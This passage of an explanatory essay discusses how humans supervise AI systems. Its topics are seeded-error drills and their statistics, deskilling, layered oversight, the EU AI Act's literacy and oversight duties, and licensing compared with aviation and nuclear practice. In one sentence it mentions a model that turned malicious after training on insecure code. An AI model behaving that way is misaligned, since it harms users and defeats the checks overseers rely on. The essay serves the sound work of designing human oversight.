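A hospital that copied the method would face two further problems. A doctor who signs a letter with an inserted wrong dose could harm a patient, whereas an officer who misses an inserted gun puts nobody in danger. The hospital's software would have to intercept every such letter and restore the correct version before sending it. The insertions could also make doctors trust the program less. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Doctors would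 blame the program for a wrong dose, though officers do not blame the X-ray machine for a gun. Telling the doctor right after each decision that the error was inserted should reduce this problem, and it also gives the doctor feedback.

### Measuring a supervisor with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that somebody inserts into the work to see whether the supervisor catches it. If a doctor catches 35 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 70%. For a rate *p* measured with *n* seeds, the 95% margin of error is approximately

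1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which here is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 13 percentage points either way. The doctor's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%.

| Seeds | 95% margin at a 70% catch rate | Time needed at one seed per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 points | 10 weeks |
| 200 | 6 points | 40 weeks |
| 800 | 3 points | More than 3 years |

Seeds are therefore a slow way to compare individuals. If a colleague catches 40 of 50, the ten-point difference between the two doctors has a margin of about 17 points, and the hospital has no good reason to prefer one over the other. It can measure its doctors as a group much faster. Twenty doctors who each get one seed a day would see 200 in two weeks, although the margin would be wider than in the table if the doctors differed a lot.

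The hospital also has to count false alarms, since a doctor who rejected every letter would catch every seed.

Seeds can help estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose that in 1,000 letters the doctor also finds 14 real errors. If the doctor catches real errors at the same 70% rate as seeds, there were about 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 real errors, and six of them reached patients. But if the seeds were easier to spot than real errors, the doctor could get the same seed results while catching only 40% of real errors, which would mean there were 35 and 21 reached patients.

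For this reason the seeds have to resemble real failures. Errors that a pharmacist or a patient discovered later make better seeds than errors from letters that doctors sent back, because a doctor has already missed them once. The number of seeds also matters, because seeding makes errors more common. If 2% of letters are wrong, one seed among a doctor's 20 daily letters raises the share to about 7%. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a hospital that seeds them only during a yearly audit will probably overestimate the share its doctors catch during the rest of the year.

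Even well-designed seeded errors test only for failures that somebody has thought of. Before 2025, nobody would have seeded a drill with a model that turned malicious after training on insecure code. Bainbridge noted that simulators have the same limit, since they cannot reproduce unknown faults, and concluded that training should teach general strategies instead of set responses. Trainers can at least use failures that the trainee has never seen. A doctor who has learned to compare each statement in a letter with the record may catch a new type of error, while one who has learned a list of ten known errors probably won't. A 70% catch rate on seeded errors still doesn't show how well that doctor would catch a failure that nobody has imagined.

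### How beginners become experts

Drills and unaided practice can maintain an existing skill. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. The same concern applies to programmers, doctors and lawyers whose first years consist largely of work that AI can now do.

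Some employers are responding by hiring fewer beginners. In The Decoder's *Returns on intuition*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the company hires more very experienced people than before, because their intuition has become more valuable now that Claude can carry out the work. That may be sensible for one company, but an employer that hires only experts depends on others to train them. If most employers do the same, there will eventually be few experts to hire.

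Others think beginners will need different skills. Some Anthropic staff compare AI to earlier programming languages, which spared programmers from managing memory by hand. Most programmers lost that skill and rarely needed it. The comparison only partly holds, because the software that translates those languages follows fixed rules, so programmers rarely need to check its output. A person still needs to check a language model's output unless a proof or test can do so.

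A more hopeful view is that beginners can learn from the AI itself. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, some of whom learned new skills with AI. It suggests that people's judgement can grow as AI lets them do more. A senior engineer at Anthropic regretted that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

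In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most of the 13 developers interviewed said that learning with AI was quicker but shallower. In 12 of the 13 interviews, developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to write a piece of code, though they still asked about business rules and the overall design. Some juniors protected themselves with rules, such as never using a function they did not understand. One junior who set such rules had been in the job for only four months.

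Whether people benefit from practising with AI may depend on how they use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests. The researchers suggest that contests that ban AI select for people who use it to practise more rather than to avoid practising. The study did not assign anyone to use AI, so the slower improvement may have had other causes.

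*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why disputes about these effects are hard to settle. Experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. AI companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people, but show what they produce and not what they could do alone. The data could therefore show a profession's output rising for years while it failed to develop new experts.

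Employers can act before better data are available. A hospital could have new doctors write some of their letters before they see the program's draft, then compare the two and discuss the differences with a senior colleague. This takes senior doctors' time, which is probably the main reason employers will be tempted to skip it. The hospital would also have to make sure that the new doctors wrote the letters themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

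## Dividing the competence among people, and what the law requires

A doctor who has practised spotting wrong doses, and who still writes some letters unaided, may know nothing about backups, error rates or the supplier's contract. Hardly anyone knows all of these well, and the hospital doesn't need anyone who does, because it can divide the work. The doctor can judge the letters, a tester can estimate how often they are wrong, and the network administrator can limit what the program can access.

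Somebody has to have each competence, and these people need to know a little about one another's work. A doctor who does not know that the supplier can replace the model has no reason to tell anyone about a new kind of error.

### Three layers of supervision

Gaube and colleagues divide supervision into three layers. People in the real-time layer watch individual outputs and can correct them before they do harm. People in the systemic layer look at many outputs over weeks or months and can change the system or the way others use it. People in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts.

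Their radiology example is a program that looks for bleeding on CT scans of the head. It marks suspicious areas, estimates how likely a bleed is, and moves urgent scans up the radiologist's list.

| Layer | Who supervises | What they need to know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | How to read head scans, and where this program tends to fail | Override or ignore the result for one patient |
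| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety staff, system designers | How to audit results, investigate incidents and judge the program's limits | Restrict or suspend the program, or have it retrained |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | The rules on medical devices and how to audit against them | Impose sanctions or withdraw certification |

The layers are useful because some failures are visible only from one of them. Suppose the program misses 2% of bleeds, and a change in how the hospital takes its scans doubles this to 4%. A radiologist who sees 50 bleeds in half a year can now expect two misses instead of one. But even without the change, the chance of two or more misses would be about 26%, so two misses are no reason for alarm. Ten such radiologists together can expect 20 misses instead of ten, and without the change, the chance of 20 or more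 would be below 1%. Someone who looks at all ten radiologists' results therefore has good evidence of a problem that none of them could have recognised alone. But an audit next month would be too late to help a patient who is bleeding now.

The layers describe roles, so one person can work in several. A radiologist who overrides a result is supervising in real time, and can also report a pattern of such results to people in the systemic layer. The real-time supervisor need not be a professional. In another of the framework's examples, automated insulin delivery for diabetes, the supervisor is usually the patient, or sometimes a parent or school nurse if the patient is a child. Clinicians review the accumulated data every three months. The parent has to notice when the device's readings do not fit the child's symptoms, but does not need to analyse data.

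### Supervision before and after a decision

Oversight can also be first-degree or second-degree. A first-degree supervisor, such as a doctor who signs each draft letter, can change a decision before it takes effect. A second-degree supervisor, such as an auditor who reads last month's letters, reviews decisions afterwards and can only correct them. The two degrees differ in timing, so they do not match the three layers exactly. For example, a doctor who rereads letters the day after they went out is checking single outputs but can no longer stop them.

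The timing affects what a supervisor has to know. The doctor who signs the drafts must know enough medicine to recognise a wrong dose within a minute or two. The auditor can look things up and ask specialists, so they don't need a full medical education, but they do need enough statistics to discover, for example, that letters about patients who speak little English leave out more warnings.

If a system acts without waiting for anyone, only second-degree oversight is possible once it is running. A bank's program that blocks suspicious card payments works this way. The person who sets how suspicious a payment must look to be blocked has more influence than anyone who reviews the blocked payments later, and so needs competence too, even if nobody calls the job supervision. Correcting the decision later is usually enough for a blocked payment, which the bank can release, but not for a wrong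 dose that a patient has already taken.

### Gaps between roles

Two supervisors can be worse than one. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they noticed that responsibility could get lost between two people formally assigned to supervise. Each may assume that the other is checking. Suppose a careful supervisor catches 70% of errors. Two equally careful people working independently will catch 91%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 45%, together they catch 1 − 0.55², or about 70%, so the employer pays for a second supervisor without catching more errors.

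A problem can also go unaddressed when it spans more than one job. The program in the hiring example transcribes video interviews and scores the applicants. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, particularly for applicants whose first language is not English, and may lower those applicants' scores. The hiring manager can see that one transcript is bad. A technician can see that a whole group's scores are falling, and a compliance officer can judge whether this is unfair. If the manager ignores the bad scores without reporting them, and the technician treats the group's falling scores as a technical matter, the compliance officer never hears about either.

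In air traffic control, safety engineers help close this kind of gap. They find the causes of problems that controllers report and use what they learn to write technical specifications for developers. A hospital would need someone similar to turn a doctor's complaint that the program "keeps getting blood thinners wrong" into a request the supplier can act on. That person would need some knowledge of both medicine and software but wouldn't have to be an expert in either.

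Dividing competence among people also makes it easier to blame the wrong person. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can make individual supervisors scapegoats for failures. When a doctor misses an error in the fortieth letter of the day, the doctor is easier to identify than the committee that set the workload.

### AI literacy in EU law

The AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. The company that sells the letter-writing program is a provider, and the hospital is a deployer.

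*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let providers, deployers and affected people "make an informed deployment of AI systems" and become aware of AI's opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. How much each needs depends on their rights and obligations under the Act. The definition does not cover finding an error, overriding an output or stopping a system.

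In 2026, lawmakers weakened the Article 4 duty to promote this literacy. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* describes the earlier version, which required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate or use AI systems for them. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They must still consider the knowledge and experience of the people operating or using the system, the context of use, and the people on whom the system is used.

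The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the reasons. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated that it burdened smaller companies in particular. The preamble adds that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal duties and penalties. This last reason is weak, because organisations that already treat literacy as a priority lose little from a strict duty, and the others need it. The burden argument is stronger, because no trial has established that literacy training makes people better supervisors.

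A hospital could probably satisfy the new Article 4 by running a suitable course, without checking whether staff learned anything. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises organisations to document their training measures, but its *AI literacy* page notes that the Act requires no certificate for taking part. Expectations may become more definite, because the Commission must now publish practical examples and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must recommend common objectives.

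### What the AI Act requires of supervisors

The Act's rules on supervision, in Articles 14 and 26, apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and some AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A program that only drafts letters may fall into neither group, in which case the only one of these duties that would apply to the hospital is the one in Article 4.

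The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about design. It requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables the assigned people to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column of the table below shows what each would mostly require.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it mostly takes |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour | Knowledge of this system's record and known failures |
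| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | AI literacy |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Subject expertise, and knowing what the system's scores mean |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Subject expertise and authority |
| (e) Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | A working stop function and practice in using it |

A general course would cover (b) and perhaps the beginnings of (a) and (c). But (b) requires only awareness, which may not help much. The pathologists in the blood cell experiment knew the red dot was often wrong, but it still influenced them.

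In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that Article 14 require supervisors to have a sufficient level of AI literacy, but the final article does not use the term. Parliament also wanted an exception for interventions that would increase the risk or make the system perform worse. The final article leaves out this exception too, though its stated aim of minimising risk gives a supervisor no reason to make such interventions.

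Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If two checkers each wrongly confirm 10% of false matches and wrongly reject 5% of true ones, and their errors are independent, the rule will let through only 1% of the false matches but block 9.75% of the true ones. The second check therefore reduces mistaken identifications but increases missed matches. It protects people less if the same lookalikes fool both checkers.

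The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do great harm in these areas, so the exception could remove much of the protection the rule offers.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign supervision to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A person who checks single outputs may be unable to do all this, but the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so it seems to allow a team to share the work.

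The 2026 regulation postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The Act thus treats general literacy and the competence of supervisors as different things:

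| | Article 4 | Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | All AI systems | High-risk systems |
| People | Staff and others who operate or use the system for the organisation | People assigned to supervise it |
| Duty | Support the development of their AI literacy | Choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them |
| Required level | None for any individual | "Necessary", which the Act does not define |
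| Applies | Already, in its new form since 27 July 2026 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Article 26(2) is the stricter of the two, but it requires no examination, qualification or minimum amount of training. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence of compliance. A chart identifies the supervisor but doesn't show whether that person can find an error. The Commission's future guidelines have to cover Articles 14 and 26, and could specify better evidence.

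### Checking whether supervisors are competent

Spain has issued advice that goes further than the Act. A guide from its AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), which predates the 2026 changes, recommends that organisations train supervisors and evaluate what they have learned. It also suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode, a kind of seeded-error drill. In the agency's example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose.

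This is a much better test than a questionnaire, because it measures the work the supervisor is supposed to do. AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, since a deliberate error could do harm in live use. However, people who know they are being tested are likely to look harder than usual. An organisation that follows the advice also has to decide how many errors to insert and what share a person must catch.

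For high-risk uses, AESIA's guide also generally recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. This advice is less convincing, because with a fast AI agent, the hospital's staff would sign off on every action without being able to read them all.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor could check compliance with Article 14. The simpler way is to use a checklist. The auditor might check whether the supervisor has been told about people's tendency to trust AI too much, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. A hospital could meet all three requirements after one afternoon's course, even if its doctors then missed every wrong dose.

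The expensive way to test supervision is to run an experiment. People supervise the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the outputs they should. This measures effectiveness directly, but it needs specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not carry over to another hospital. Somebody also has to decide whether to repeat the experiment after every update or change of staff. Some requirements have no agreed right answer to score against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once.

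Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when the checklist does not give a clear result. The severity of the possible harm seems a better reason to run one, because a supervisor could pass every item on the checklist and still catch nothing, and the auditor would have no warning. To save money, a provider could run one large experiment for all its customers. Each hospital could then do a short local check, since the provider's volunteers may have had more time per letter than the hospital's doctors do.

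### Pilots, reactor operators and bank models

Some industries test the people who supervise their machines. To command a jet or other large aircraft, a pilot needs both a licence and a type rating, a qualification for one type of aircraft, such as the Airbus A320. To earn the rating, the pilot trains on that type and has to handle normal and emergency situations in a test, usually in a simulator. Airline pilots then return for regular checks.

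In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the people who operate a reactor's controls. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, part of it normally in a simulator. The licence is for a particular plant and lasts six years. Operators take a new operating test every year and must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep the licence active. The shift requirement directly addresses deskilling, and the AI Act has no similar requirement.

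These licences work because the machine stays much the same for years, engineers know many of the ways it can fail, and a simulator can reproduce those failures safely. Examiners can therefore decide in advance what a competent person should do when, say, an engine catches fire.

AI supervision already has something like a flight simulator. A hospital can replay old letters with errors inserted, or the log of an agent's session, far more cheaply than an airline can simulate a flight. But AI supervision mostly lacks a machine that stays the same. If the supplier replaces the model every four months, a six-year licence would span 18 models. Knowledge of failures is also incomplete, and examinations and drills with seeded errors can test only for failures that somebody has already discovered.

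Even in aviation, a qualification can remain valid after the aircraft has changed in ways the training did not cover. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down when a sensor gave a false reading. Pilots with a type rating for the previous 737 could move to the new model without simulator training, and their manuals did not describe the software. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, American regulators required simulator training.

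Banks have a looser arrangement that depends less on a stable machine. They use statistical models for decisions such as whom to lend to, and a bad model can lose them a lot of money. The 2011 version of the American guidance on model risk, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, calls for "effective challenge", in which objective and informed people examine a model critically, identify its limits and get it changed where necessary. These people need competence, an incentive to look for faults, and enough influence for others to act on what they find.

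Nobody has to pass an examination to meet this standard, so it is not a licence. An outside examiner can still ask the bank for evidence that a challenge changed something, such as a model it withdrew or restricted. A hospital could apply the same standard to the people who supervise its letter-writing program as a whole. The standard would be less useful for the doctors who sign the letters, because influence and good incentives do not help them notice a wrong dose.

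### Arguments for and against licensing AI supervisors

A licence would make supervision depend on evidence about the person rather than their place in the organisational chart. The evidence need not be very precise to be useful. Suppose an examination contains 100 letters, 50 of them wrong, and a doctor has to catch at least 35 of the wrong ones to pass. A doctor whose true catch rate is 60% has about a 10% chance of passing, and one whose true rate is 80% has about a 3% chance of failing. Such a test can keep out most of the bad supervisors, though it cannot rank two good doctors. It would also need a limit on false alarms, since otherwise a doctor who rejected every letter would pass.

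Outside examiners also have less reason than an employer to pass people who work fast and rarely object. A licensed supervisor might find it easier to refuse unsafe work, because colleagues could not replace the supervisor with someone unqualified.

But somebody has to decide what the licence covers. A general licence to supervise AI could test only what applies to all systems, which is mostly AI literacy. A licence for one system and one task would test the right skill, but would go out of date with each significant update. At two minutes a letter, the examination above takes three hours and 20 minutes. Repeating it for 20 doctors after each of three updates a year would take 200 hours of their time, plus the work of preparing new errors. A large hospital could manage this for its riskiest systems, but a small practice with ten AI products could not.

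Licensing would also exclude people whom nobody can replace. A parent who watches a child's insulin device at night is supervising a system that could kill the child. The parent needs good instruction and a clear alarm, but no sensible regulator would take the device away because the parent failed an exam.

Another objection is that a licence could make supervision look better than it is. After an accident, an employer could point to the supervisor's licence even if the employer had given that person too many letters to check. This is a reason to license the working arrangement as well as the person, including how many items the supervisor checks per hour and the supervisor's power to stop the system.

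The case for licensing is strongest for specific tasks where a missed error does serious and irreversible harm, and where test results expire when the system changes significantly. For most other uses, a hospital would probably gain more by spending the same money on regular checks of real work.

### Supervision that depends on the system's record

A regulator can also adjust supervision to how much experience people have with the system. Suppose a state lets an AI system prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of creams. The state might require three stages of supervision:

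| Patients | What the doctor does | Upper bound on the error rate after a clean stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription in advance | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The bounds in the last column follow from the rule of three and assume that the doctor recognises every error. The doctor moves from first-degree to second-degree oversight after 100 patients, when a clean record would still be compatible with three wrong prescriptions in every 100. That error rate may be acceptable for acne creams, most of which do little lasting harm if wrongly prescribed, but it would be reckless for blood thinners.

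This approach avoids some of the difficulties of a licence. The state does not need to know in advance how the system will fail, and the approach concentrates doctors' time on the period when people know least about the system. But the number of patients is informative only if errors have consequences, so the state also needs to decide how many errors would stop the system from moving to the next stage. The count should start from zero when the company changes the model, and for any group of patients, such as pregnant women, missing from the earlier stages.

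A weekly sample can also miss a new problem for some time. If the error rate rose to 5%, a doctor who checked 20 prescriptions a week would have a 36% chance of seeing no error in the first week. And if the doctor overlooked errors in the earlier stages, the state would have relaxed its supervision partly because the doctor was not good enough at finding them.
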